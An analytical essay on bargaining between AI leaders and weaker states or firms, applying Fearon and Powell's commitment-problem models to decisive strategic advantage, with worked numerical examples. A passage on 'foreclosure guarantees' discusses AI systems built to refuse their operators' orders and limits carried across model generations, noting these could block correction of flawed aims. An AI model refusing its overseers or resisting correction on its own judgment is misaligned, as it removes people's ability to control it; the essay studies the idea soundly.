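# Demanding Structural Concessions from AI Leaders Before Their Lead Becomes Decisive

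## Who bargains with whom, and over what

A handful of companies, most of them American, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many more states and firms supply those companies with chips, money, land and customers, but have little say in what the companies build or who may use it. If AI becomes powerful enough to determine who holds military and economic power, the first state or company to build such a system could dictate terms to everyone else. A leading state or company can promise beforehand to share, but writers on AI strategy disagree about what such a promise is worth and what others should ask for instead.

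One view is that whoever is behind should obtain a structural concession now, because a promise about future conduct will not bind the leader once its lead is decisive. Unlike a pledge, which only states what its maker intends to do, a structural concession immediately changes who controls something, such as a copy of an AI model or a vote on a governing board, and the other side can check that the change has happened.

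### The basic terms

The leader is the state or company closest to the most capable AI, and others seek concessions from it. A weaker party is any state, company or coalition that is behind the leader but has leverage over it, meaning that it can make the leader worse off by withholding, blocking or doing something.

Much of the bargaining concerns model weights and compute. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever has them and enough chips can run the model. They are stored as a file, which a thief or a treaty partner can copy. Compute is the chips and data centres on which developers train and run models. The buildings, machinery and power supply take years to put in place and sit on some country's territory.

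A decisive lead is an advantage so large that its holder can impose its will and others can no longer stop or punish it. The literature usually uses the term "decisive strategic advantage". The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines this as superiority sufficient for complete world domination, and adds that domination may require much more than the ability to destroy. A leader's promises become unenforceable once nobody can punish it for breaking them, which can happen well before it is able to dominate the world. But a state with nuclear weapons might keep the power to punish long after it had lost any hope of catching up in AI.

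An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that progress becomes very rapid. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and that an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century. Such rapid progress would make bargaining difficult, because new treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and a lead of a few months could become much larger in that time.

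In bargaining theory, a commitment problem arises when a deal that both sides would prefer fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and nothing will prevent this. The promise behind such a deal is time-inconsistent, meaning that its maker has an interest in giving it now and in abandoning it later. This can be true even of a sincere promise, because a government that intends to comply may be succeeded by one that sees no reason to.

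### The view and its sources

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the United States and China have reason to bargain while neither knows which of them will win the race to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in every field of strategic importance. The paper calls this uncertainty a "veil of ignorance", after the philosophical idea of choosing rules before knowing one's own place under them. Each country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything, and the two could in principle bind themselves to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Once superintelligence exists, the paper argues, the winner no longer has an incentive to share.

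The paper applies the same reasoning within a country. Today virtually all Americans might agree that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain massive power from AI, those people will do more to keep it, and restrictions introduced then will come too late.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a similar argument using an insurance analogy in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work.) A householder and an insurer can both gain from a contract until lightning strikes the house, and after that they have nothing to trade. Likewise, once one great power pulls ahead of another, it is too late to negotiate a deal. Even a deal made earlier has no higher authority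 to enforce it, and sanctions or a bad reputation are unlikely to deter a state that expects to be beyond their reach. The essay tentatively ranks resource-sharing deals between major powers as the most promising of the early agreements it considers, but also the least tractable.

Behind a veil of ignorance, rivals might sign an agreement early because none of them yet knows who will win. Once the winner is known, the agreement is still only a promise, so something else has to hold the winner to it. That need motivates the demand for structural concessions.

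Tom Davidson's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?* (Forethought, 2026) is the fullest application of this idea to weaker states. It sets out a plan for the middle powers, states such as the UK, Japan and South Korea that lack a leading AI programme but matter to the supply of chips, capital or markets. Davidson expects American companies to develop superintelligence in American data centres under American jurisdiction, and he proposes a two-stage response.

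In the first stage, the middle powers keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI progress accelerates. Their biggest source of leverage is access to frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, which they would obtain by helping the United States compete with China. If Washington refuses access, they should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead, though Davidson admits this is far outside what politicians would now consider. In the second stage, they use their leverage to ensure that superintelligence, once built, refuses to help the United States or China disempower them.

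Davidson thinks success at either stage would be enough. States that stay competitive never need to bind anyone, and those that fall far behind can survive if a bound superintelligence protects them. But the second stage gets harder the longer the middle powers wait, because the United States pulls further ahead and they have less to bargain with. Under Forethought's plan, they would therefore start at once with smaller demands, such as to see the specifications that govern the behaviour of powerful AI models in US government use.

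The plan also faces the commitment problem. Even if the allies keep supplying chips and the United States keeps granting access, Washington could change its mind once it has superintelligence and no longer needs allied support. Davidson puts so little trust in the promise alone that he suggests an extreme remedy, which he credits to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The allies would get a kill switch that could destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access.

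Davidson also lists drawbacks. A world of several strong powers may be more prone to war and reckless competition, and alerting the middle powers to superintelligence could speed up its arrival. One reader of the revised version, *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion*, objected that it is pointless to increase the risk of a misaligned superintelligence, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, to give some nations a larger share of the future. This objection is strong against demands that would speed up development or spread dangerous models, but much weaker against a demand for inspection.

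### Four pairings

The United States and China have the most at stake and the fewest means of enforcement. Whichever of them falls behind wants a guarantee that the winner will leave it sovereign and give it a share of the gains. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a forecast by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that great powers would fear for their survival if a rival built superintelligence alone, and would use cyberattacks or even physical strikes to prevent it. If that forecast is right, the country that is behind can back its demands with the threat of force, which most weaker parties cannot do.

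America's allies want frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, comparable access for their armed forces, and safety from coercion if the gap in AI becomes too wide to close. Not everyone thinks the allies should focus on bargaining over control. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in bringing frontier AI into their governments and economies. The two approaches partly overlap, because Davidson also counts adoption as a source of leverage. The more an ally uses American AI, the more it costs the developers to cut that ally off. But being cut off would also harm the ally more, which weakens its bargaining position.

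A government wants to know what an AI developer's model can do before its release, and to be able to stop a release it considers dangerous. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order in early June 2026 asking developers to let US agencies test their models for 30 days before release. The order relies on the developers' consent. A right to test models without that consent would be a structural concession.

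The US government is the weaker party here in that it lacks the weights and most of the engineers who understand them, but it has legal power and has used it. Bloomberg reporters Ghaffary and Eastland write in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, held back its GPT-5.6 Sol model at the government's request and offered a preview only to partners the administration had approved. Developers also make demands. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is suing the Pentagon, which moved to designate it a supply-chain risk after the two sides failed to renegotiate a contract. According to Davidson, the government threatened Anthropic because of a dispute over the use of the company's models for mass surveillance.

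The partners that fund or supply a developer want a say in how it uses what they provide, and a secure share of the result. Investors can withhold money and chipmakers can withhold chips. Researchers can withhold labour, and they are the clearest example of how a partner's leverage can run out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that machine-learning researchers could form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain red lines. They would have to do it soon, because they will lose most of their influence once AI has automated their work.

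A party's bargaining strength can depend on whom it is bargaining with. Anthropic is in a stronger position than its investors and customers but is vulnerable to Washington. An ally that bargains only with the company may therefore win terms the company has no power to keep.

### A pledge and a working copy

Giving another party a working copy of an AI model and the chips to run it is a structural concession, while promising them access is a pledge. Events in June 2026 showed the difference in practice.

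On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order suspended access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all customers. The company believed the government was concerned about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, but disagreed that the finding justified a recall.

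The Commerce Department eased some of the restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Ghaffary and Eastland report that the company had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks" and had agreed to work with the government on protocols and standards for future models. The government had great leverage but settled for something close to a pledge, perhaps because it kept the power to issue another directive.

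Foreign customers had no such power. For almost three weeks, Anthropic could not deliver whatever it had promised them, though nothing in the published accounts suggests bad faith. Its partners could not count on each other's restraint either. *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5* relays a Financial Times report that the controls followed warnings from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, and from other companies.

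If an allied government had held the weights of Fable 5 in a data centre on its own soil, with chips that nobody abroad could switch off, the directive would have stopped updates and technical help, but the model would have kept running. A leader can break a promise of access by simply stopping a service, but to undo this concession it would have to seize the copy, sabotage the machines or coerce the ally into shutting them down, all of which are slower, more visible and harder. Because a leader cannot reliably recall a copy, it will resist handing one over. The copy's value to the ally is limited, however, because newer models will soon overtake it.

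### What the view takes for granted

The case for demanding structural concessions now depends on three assumptions, which are best kept in mind as open questions.

It is unclear whether anyone can gain a decisive lead. If several developers stay close together, the leader will still need customers, suppliers and allies, and promises will be as binding as they are in ordinary politics. Davidson concedes that access to frontier AI might keep the middle powers economically relevant indefinitely, because most of the factories, expertise and physical labour that turn AI into income lie outside the United States. A state that had given up a lot for a structural concession would then have gained protection it did not need.

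*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that middle powers acting alone are largely unable to press a superpower into halting its pursuit of superintelligence. It uses the term "Vassal's Wager" for the policy of siding with one superpower and hoping that it wins. This policy fails if the superpower loses control of the AI it builds, even if it wins the race. Halting a national programme is a very large demand, though, and a state that cannot secure a halt might still secure a right of inspection.

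The hardest objection to Davidson's second stage is that concessions might not outlast the lead. To be bound, the United States would have to be unable to attack the middle powers even if it retrained the AI, switched it off, trained a stronger one or destroyed the data centres that run it. Davidson concedes that this means permanently transferring military and political power to AI, which might strike Americans as insane and which outsiders would find extremely hard to verify. His revised version limits the commitment to two years. That might cover a burst of progress driven by software alone, after which the allies' hold over the chip supply would count for more.

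A concession may not survive a decisive lead. A leader strong enough to ignore every promise may also be strong enough to seize a data centre abroad, or to build newer models that make the one running there irrelevant. A concession is therefore most useful if it keeps the lead from becoming decisive.

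## Why a promise loses force once the lead is decisive

The argument that a leader will stop keeping its promises comes from the study of war. War is hard to explain because it is destructive, so two states could both do better by agreeing beforehand on roughly the settlement that fighting would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gave two reasons why even rational governments that want to avoid the costs of war may fail to agree. They may hide or exaggerate their strength, so each misjudges what the other will accept. Or both may see a deal they prefer to war but be unable to trust each other to keep it, because no higher authority can enforce it.

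The commitment problem is the inability to rely on a deal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's reasons to the run-up to superintelligence, and gives more weight to this one. The commitment problem also affects parties that would never go to war, provided they can secure a share for themselves, at some loss, while they are still strong. Below, "breaking off" means any step of this kind, such as an ally's refusal to sell chips.

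### When no payment is large enough

In each period of Fearon's model, a rising state makes a demand over the same dispute, and a declining state either accepts it or fights. The rising state is less likely to win a war in the first period than in any later one. The declining state can foresee that once the rising state is stronger, it will demand as much as it can without making war the better choice for the declining state. To prevent a war in the first period, the rising state can at most give up everything in dispute for that period. If the coming loss of power is large compared with the harm from a war, even this is too little, and the declining state does better to fight before it weakens.

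The rising state need not be greedy or dishonest. Fearon assumes that both sides know each other's strength and motives perfectly and that both want to avoid war. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later more than it fears an attack. In Fearon's example, the war over Kuwait, the United States had no reason to expect an Iraqi invasion of its own territory, but an Iraq that dominated the Gulf's oil could have charged more for it, whatever Saddam Hussein intended at the time. Similarly, a leader that never threatened anyone could still set the price of access to superintelligence, and a weaker party with no alternative would have to pay.

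*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that the same mechanism can explain several kinds of conflict that look different. In Powell's model, two parties divide benefits that arrive each period, and neither can commit to a future division. Each can use some form of power to lock in a share, but doing so destroys part of the total, and the amount each can lock in changes over time. Powell applies this to coups, civil wars and wars between states. The model also fits a supplier that cuts off a customer it expects to become too strong.

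Let the leader be party 1 and the weaker party be party 2. M₁(t) and M₂(t) are the amounts each can secure in period t by using its power. B is the present value of everything the parties can divide, now and later. Both parties weight a benefit one period away by the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1.

In the next period, the leader will never accept less than M₁(t+1), because it can secure that much without anyone's agreement. The most it can credibly offer today is therefore all of the current benefits plus whatever remains of the future once it has taken M₁(t+1), which comes to B − δM₁(t+1). The weaker party breaks off if it can secure more than this by itself, that is, if M₂(t) > B − δM₁(t+1). Rearranging the terms and subtracting M₁(t) from both sides gives Powell's condition:

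δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side measures how far power shifts towards the leader from one period to the next. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two parties together save by not breaking off. A deal fails when the shift is larger than the surplus.

Even a moderate shift in power can undermine a promise, but it has to happen quickly. In Powell's version of Fearon's model, if war destroys a tenth of what is in dispute and both states are patient, an increase of just over 11 percentage points in the rising state's chance of winning is enough. If the same increase is spread over many periods, each step may stay below the surplus saved by avoiding war, and the parties can keep renegotiating. An intelligence explosion would produce a large shift in a short time.

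Fearon also considers bargains over sources of power. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad, partly because the Finns feared he would use them to press for more. An ally that sells advanced chips to the leader is in a similar position, since each sale makes the leader a little stronger in the next negotiation.

Powell reports a later result of Fearon's that makes such bargains look less likely to end in war. If each small concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, the two sides never fight. The state making the demands gains ground step by step, because the other always finds conceding a little more at least as good as fighting. Bargaining breaks down only where a concession causes a sudden jump in power. An ally selling chips could still lose its whole position without ever reaching a point where resisting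 was better than conceding.

These results come from models, and history supports them only in part. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing strength, and Russia had no way to guarantee that it would hold back in the Balkans once it was stronger. But Fearon doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself, and thinks it combined with other causes to make Berlin more willing to risk war. A weaker party that sees that it is losing power may also do nothing about it, especially if its government is divided or does not believe the forecasts.

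Fearon also suggests a remedy. If states can reliably transfer the sources of military power to one another, a rising state may gain by giving away or limiting some of its new strength, because this can spare it an attack. He cites the old European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals matching gains. A structural concession applies the same idea to chips, model weights or rights of control instead of territory.

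### A two-period example

Suppose a leader and a weaker party will divide two pies, one now and one later. The weaker party can break off now and keep 40% of each pie, but each side then loses 10. If it waits, it can defend only 5% of the second pie, whatever the leader has promised.

If each pie is worth 100, breaking off gives the weaker party 40 + 40 − 10 = 70. If it waits, it can count on 5 from the second pie, so it needs at least 65 from the first. The leader can give it that much, since the whole first pie would bring the weaker party's total to 105. Giving 65 is also better for the leader, which would get 35 now and 95 later, or 130, compared with 60 + 60 − 10 = 110 after a break. Any transfer from 65 to 85 leaves neither side worse off than a break would, so they can reach a deal without relying on the leader's promises about the second pie, which are worthless.

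If the second pie is worth 1,000 instead, breaking off gives the weaker party 40 + 400 − 10 = 430. The leader can still offer at most 150, which is the whole first pie (100) plus the 5% of the second (50) that the weaker party could defend anyway. So no offer from the leader is enough to prevent a break, even though both sides would lose by it.

| | Second pie of 100 | Second pie of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
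| Weaker party's total if it breaks off | 70 | 430 |
| Leader's total if the weaker party breaks off | 110 | 650 |
| Most the leader can credibly offer | 105 | 150 |
| Can a payment now prevent the break? | Yes | No |

Powell's condition gives the same answer. With no discounting, the shift in power is 950 − 650 = 300 when the second pie is worth 1,000, far above the surplus of 20. When the two pies are equal, the shift is 95 − 110 = −15, which is below the surplus.

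A deal is still possible with the larger second pie, but it has to cover who controls that pie. If the first-period shares stay at 40 and 60, the weaker party needs 390 from the second pie to match what it would get by breaking off, and the leader needs 590. Both are satisfied only if the weaker party controls 39% to 41% of the second pie. The range is narrow because the two sides together lose only 20 if they break off.

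Control means that the weaker party can defend its share once the leader would prefer to take it back. A treaty clause that grants 40% would not help if the weaker party could still defend only 5%. Money does not much reduce the share the weaker party must control. Even if the leader gave up the entire first pie, the weaker party would still need control over a third of the second.

Expected growth leads the weaker party to demand control instead of money. With equal pies, the leader could buy off the weaker party even if that party were going to lose everything later, because 100 now is more than the 70 it would get from a break. With the shares and costs unchanged, a payment is no longer enough once the second pie is worth more than 200. Today's economy cannot pay for a large share of one ten times its size. A long future can have the same effect without growth. Powell's pies are all the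 same size, but they continue indefinitely, and together the later ones can be worth more than anything the leader could pay today.

The example's most important assumption is that breaking off now protects the weaker party's share of the second pie as well as the first. An ally that stops selling chips might only delay the leader and end up just as weak. If breaking off secured 40% of the first pie but only 5% of the second, the weaker party would get 80, less than the 90 it would get by keeping its 40% now and accepting 5% later without breaking off. Its threat to break off would then not be credible, and it could not demand control or even a payment.

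The second pie also grows to 1,000 even if the two sides break off cooperation. If a break would limit it to 500, the weaker party would accept control of as little as 19%, and the leader would concede as much as 71% to avoid the break. A weaker party therefore has much more room to bargain if its cooperation speeds up the leader's progress than if it is merely a nuisance.

Both sides also know all the numbers, give the future the same weight as the present, and value the thousandth unit as much as the first. A state that mostly wanted to live comfortably might be content with 150, but one that feared for its independence might not accept 5% of the power in the world, whatever it was offered in return. Finally, the leader compensates the weaker party only out of the first pie. If it could instead hand over lasting assets, such as factories or computing capacity that the weaker party could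 hold on to, doing so would itself transfer control.

### Why it is hard for a leader to bind itself

The example assumes that the leader cannot commit itself to sharing the second pie. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026), researchers at GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examine whether it could. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead to destroy them as independent states, which they call "trampling". They want to keep frightened adversaries from starting a preventive war.

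They identify two obstacles. The power-shift problem is that a reassurance has to work when the leader is far stronger than it is now. How the United States behaves while others can still constrain it is weak evidence of how it would behave if they could not. A penalty that looks heavy today may also become trivial, because any fixed sum matters less to a country that AI has made vastly richer.

The type-shift problem is that the leader's aims may change. In models of signalling, a state's "type" is its hidden motives, and the standard solutions assume that these stay fixed. But governments change, and those who stay in office may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. In Patell and Guest's model, even a small doubt about the leader's future aims can undo a sincere signal. An adversary that believes the leader is restrained today will still choose conflict if the chance that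 the leader later turns aggressive exceeds the loss from conflict divided by the loss from being trampled. If being trampled is ten times as bad as conflict, a chance above 10% is enough.

Divisions inside a country can also spoil a deal. Powell shows that a faction in power may choose a war that leaves the country worse off if fighting improves the faction's own chances of staying in office. Similarly, a government might refuse to share control of AI, even if its country would gain from sharing, because doing so would weaken the government's position at home.

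Governments usually make promises credible by arranging to suffer a cost if they break them, which political scientists call tying hands. The simplest way is to promise in public, so that voters and foreign governments will punish a breach. In the basic model that Patell and Guest use, this restrains an aggressive leader only if the penalty is at least as large as its gain from dominance, and that gain could be immense. American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States benefits. Foreign governments may no longer be able to punish a country with a decisive lead. Some cost would remain, since ruling as a tyrant is less attractive than being widely admired, but Patell and Guest doubt that this is enough by itself.

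A leader could instead spend heavily now to show good faith, but this is a poor sign of restraint when the leader is on its way to a decisive lead. Sunk costs can be informative in an ordinary crisis, where a state that mobilises its troops at great expense shows that it cares about the outcome. But an aggressive AI leader has even more reason than a restrained one to keep its rivals calm, because it needs time to become dominant, so it will match whatever a restrained leader spends. Patell and Guest prove that, in their model, any expense large enough to deter the aggressive leader would also deter the restrained one.

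Instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a base abroad, are those a state must keep paying whatever it does later. They fail for the same reason. If a leader paid for free AI services in allied countries every year, those countries would enjoy the services but learn almost nothing about how the leader would treat them once it no longer needed them.

Patell and Guest find it more promising for the leader to give up something it can recover only by keeping its word. For example, it could leave valuable assets, such as chips held abroad, with a third party. This does not depend on anyone wanting to punish a breach. But the assets must be worth more to the leader than dominance, and a leader with overwhelming power might take them back.

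Their strongest remedy is a foreclosure guarantee, an action taken now that makes trampling very difficult or impossible later, whatever the leader then wants. The leader might build only AI systems that lack abilities such as designing radically new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or it might build systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them against other countries, even when the operator tells them to. Adversaries who were sure of such a guarantee would need no other reassurance.

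Patell and Guest acknowledge that this is far off. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Adversaries would have to check the systems they knew about and be convinced that no secret ones existed. An AI that refused to attack anyone could still make scientific discoveries that its owner used to build weapons. It might also help develop a successor without the same limits, unless each generation reliably passed them on. But limits that persisted this way could prevent people from correcting a dangerous mistake in the AI's aims.

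Foreclosure guarantees overlap with structural concessions, but many structural concessions foreclose nothing. A seat on a governing board, for example, will not protect its holder after the balance of power has shifted if the leader can dissolve the board. In the two-period example, a concession protects the weaker party only if it raises the 5% that the party will be able to defend. It can do so by limiting what the leader can take, as a foreclosure guarantee does, or by giving the weaker party something that is hard to seize.

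### How much reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest argue that reassurance could still work, because the case against it assumes adversaries who are convinced that the United States is about to gain a decisive lead and would want to abuse it. Real governments are likely to be less certain. They may doubt that AI can produce a decisive lead, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one against them. They may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the reassurance has to last only until then. A modest increase in their confidence might be enough to prevent a war, and several weak measures together might provide it.

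Such doubts can matter a lot in their own model. If being trampled is ten times as bad as a conflict, an adversary certain that the United States would gain a decisive lead would tolerate a 10% chance that it would abuse that lead. An adversary that put the chance of such a lead at one in four could tolerate a 40% chance of abuse.

The reply is persuasive about war, but a government can feel safe enough not to attack and still have accepted very bad terms. Japan and the Netherlands are not going to attack the United States whatever they believe about superintelligence, so they cannot use the threshold for war to decide what to ask for. They need to know what they would lose by accepting a promise or a payment instead of control.

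Uncertainty about whether the leader will gain a decisive lead also makes payments more useful, but only up to a point. Suppose that if the leader gains a decisive lead, the second pie is worth 1,000 and the weaker party can defend only 5% of it. Otherwise, the second pie is worth 100 and the weaker party can defend 40% of it. If the chance of a decisive lead is one in ten, breaking off is worth 106 on average to the weaker party, and the leader can credibly offer up to 141, so a payment is enough. At one in five, both figures are 142. If the chance is any higher, no payment is enough and the weaker party needs control.

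One in five is not a high threshold. A government that expects AI to remain an ordinary technology can sensibly cooperate in return for money, cheap access or investment. But a government that takes the possibility of a decisive lead even moderately seriously has reason to ask for control, provided that ending cooperation would protect its share.

### A pledge that weakened under competition

Promises can lose force long before anyone is dominant. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), the new version dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer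 pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic would have a reason to abandon its old pledge when the time came to keep it, because a company that stops while its rivals continue may fall behind. It had made the pledge to the public and could rewrite it without anyone else's consent. This suggests that promises can be unreliable even when several developers are close competitors. Close competition gives outsiders more leverage over each company, but it also gives each company a stronger reason to drop any promise that slows it down.

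However, the episode is poor evidence about what a dominant leader would do. In Fearon's model, the rising state breaks its word because it has become strong enough to do so. Anthropic changed its policy when competitors were close behind or ahead of it, and the new terms leave more room for a pause when the company is well in front. Anthropic had also made the pledge unilaterally, and no other party had given up anything in return. The company published the new policy instead of quietly ignoring the old one.

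The two situations also call for different remedies. If competition makes a pledge hard to keep, getting the other developers to accept the same limit at the same time removes much of the reason to abandon it. This would achieve little against a developer with a decisive lead, because the others would no longer be constraining it.

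## How the range of possible deals narrows as a winner emerges

If an outside authority could force every leader to keep its promises, the commitment problem would disappear, but rivals would still have a reason to bargain early. While neither knows which of them will win, each can insure the other against losing. Once the winner is clear, it no longer needs that insurance.

Forethought sets out this argument in a model of two great powers that each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one will gain a decisive lead and end up with 10,000 units, while the other will fall to 1. Both know their odds of winning. They also value resources logarithmically, so every tenfold increase is worth the same to them, and going from 1 unit to 10 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

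On this scale, 10,000 units have a value of 4 and a single unit has a value of 0. At even odds, racing therefore has an expected value of 2, the same as 100 guaranteed units, which economists call the gamble's certainty equivalent. Each side should prefer any guaranteed amount above 100 units to racing, and an equal split would give it 5,000. Any division that gives each side between 1% and 99% of the total would leave both better off than racing.

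### As one side pulls ahead

Let p be the leader's chance of winning. Racing has an expected value of 4p to the leader, so the leader will accept no less than 10,000^p units, which leaves the weaker party at most 10,000 − 10,000^p. The weaker party will accept anything above 10,000^(1−p). The amounts in the table are calculated from Forethought's assumptions.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Most the weaker party can obtain | Least the weaker party accepts |
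|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9,900 | 100 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 8,415 | 6 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 6,019 | 3 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 3,690 | 2 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 880 | 1 |

The range of possible deals narrows slowly at first. A weaker party with a one in five chance of winning could, in principle, obtain 84% of everything, and both sides prefer an equal split to racing as long as each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. Beyond that, the range narrows quickly. As the stronger party's chance rises from 95% to 99%, the most the weaker party can obtain falls by three quarters.

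These amounts are ceilings, and a real bargain would probably fall well below them. If the two sides split the gains from a deal equally, the weaker party would get about 4,200 units when the leader's chance of winning was 80%, 1,850 at 95% and 440 at 99%.

The two sides may also disagree about their odds of winning. Fearon notes that if both are optimistic, they may fail to see that a deal is possible. In Forethought's model, they would have to be very optimistic for this to happen. Even if each side believed it had a 90% chance of winning, each would insist on only 3,981 units, and an equal split would satisfy both.

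The model covers only parties that might win, such as the United States and China, or two rival developers. The Netherlands and South Korea have almost no chance of building superintelligence first, so they have no insurance to offer. But they can change someone else's odds. A supplier that could cut a leader's chance from 95% to 90% would reduce what racing is worth to that leader from 6,310 guaranteed units to 3,981. The leader should be willing to give up a great deal to prevent this, but in response to the supplier's leverage, not in exchange for insurance.

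### Who gains from waiting

Forethought argues that even if the odds keep shifting, both sides should want to settle early rather than wait for better terms. The current odds are already their best estimate, so neither side can expect them to move in its favor. But movement in either direction reduces, on average, the surplus that remains after each side has received the least it would accept.

Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning, and news next year will move this to 65% or 95% with equal probability. The surplus is now 8,409 units. Next year it will be 9,577 if the chance falls to 65% or 3,689 if it rises to 95%, an average of 6,633.

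Even so, the leader may prefer to wait. If the two sides always shared the surplus equally, the leader would get 5,789 units today. By waiting it would get either 5,187 or 8,154, a gamble it values as much as a guaranteed 6,503. The weaker party would get 4,211 today, while waiting is worth only 2,981 to it. Forethought proposes that the weaker party give the leader a larger share in return for settling now. In this example, 6,600 units for the leader and 3,400 for the weaker party would suit both better than waiting.

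The two sides together lose less from delay than the fall in the surplus suggests. A deal next year would still divide all 10,000 units, and they lose the equivalent of only about 500 units by taking the risk. Delay mostly moves resources from the weaker party to the leader. A leader that refuses to negotiate yet may therefore understand its position well, and the weaker party should expect to give something up to get an early settlement.

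A company's promise to share its profits also becomes more expensive as its prospects improve. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI developers commit in advance to donating part of any extremely large profits. A company earning $5 trillion in 2060 would owe about $488 billion for that year. The paper put the present cost of this obligation at about $65 billion if the company were certain to owe it, but only $649 million if it had a 1% chance of such profits. A board might agree to the smaller sum as ordinary corporate philanthropy but would find the larger one much harder to justify to shareholders, so the time to ask is before the company looks like the winner.

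### If the leader does not mind the risk

The wide range in the table depends on the leader's aversion to risk. If both sides valued every unit equally, so that 10,000 units were worth twice as much as 5,000, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would demand its average result from racing, about 8,000 units, and the weaker party would demand about 2,000. Nothing would be left over to make a deal worthwhile, whatever the odds.

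The weaker party's fear of losing would not help it much. If the weaker party feared losing but the leader were indifferent to risk, a deal would be possible, but the weaker party could get no more than its average result from racing. When the leader has a 95% chance of winning, that is about 500 units instead of 3,690.

A deal becomes possible again if conflict is costly. Fearon imagines two parties dividing $100, who can instead pay $20 each to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. This is true even if neither party dislikes risk. The range of such splits is $40 wide, the sum of the two costs.

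In this example, the most the weaker party can get falls from $70 at even odds to $40 when its rival has an 80% chance of winning and $21 when its rival has a 99% chance. In each case, $20 of that amount is what a fight would cost the rival. Against a leader that is almost certain to win, the weaker party's bargaining power therefore comes almost entirely from the harm it can do.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race increases the risks even for its likely winner, and is therefore in nobody's interest. Adding a shared risk to Forethought's model widens the range of possible deals. If racing has a 10% chance of leaving both sides with one unit each, and the leader would otherwise win 99 times in 100, the leader should accept as little as 3,664 units. The weaker party could then obtain up to 6,336 units, compared with 880 without the shared risk.

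This helps only if the leader believes in the danger and the deal removes it. A treaty that divided the proceeds while both sides kept racing might not remove the danger. Two models give some reason to think that sharing the prize would slow the race, however. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a large enough shared portion removes the incentive to deploy dangerous AI early. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) simulates three competing labs and finds that removing the contest for leadership closes over 90% of the gap between racing and full coordination. The effect falls to 39% if the labs already have to account for the harm they impose on each other, and both figures depend on assumed values.

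It is unclear how much real leaders dislike risk. Fearon considers it plausible that most do, because they want to keep their territory and office, but names Hitler as a possible exception. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that AI could make the total to be divided so large that a smaller share, reached safely through cooperation, would be worth more to a country than what it could expect from trying to win.

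Logarithmic utility is still a strong assumption, because it implies that Washington would trade an even chance of controlling everything for a guaranteed 1%. That might be reasonable if the units were consumer goods, since 1% of an enormous economy could make a country rich. But a state holding 1% next to a rival holding 99% would probably not feel safe, and a government that cared mainly about being ahead would value the last units much more than logarithmic utility implies.

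The result also depends on how badly the loser fares. If the loser kept its original 10 units instead of falling to 1, the most a weaker party could obtain at 95% would drop from 3,690 to about 2,900. A leader with a secure nuclear arsenal has less to fear from defeat, so it has less reason to make concessions to protect itself against losing.

### The case against early deals

People who strike a deal before an intelligence explosion may not understand what they are giving up. Forethought treats this as the main objection to its own proposal. The worry is that a party may later realise that it reasoned poorly even given what it could have known. Regretting the result is not enough to show this, since buying insurance is not a mistake just because the house never burns down. A party might trade away future resources because it cannot imagine a use for them, or hold moral views that it later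 rejects. A state has the further problem that its collective values and how it makes decisions may change.

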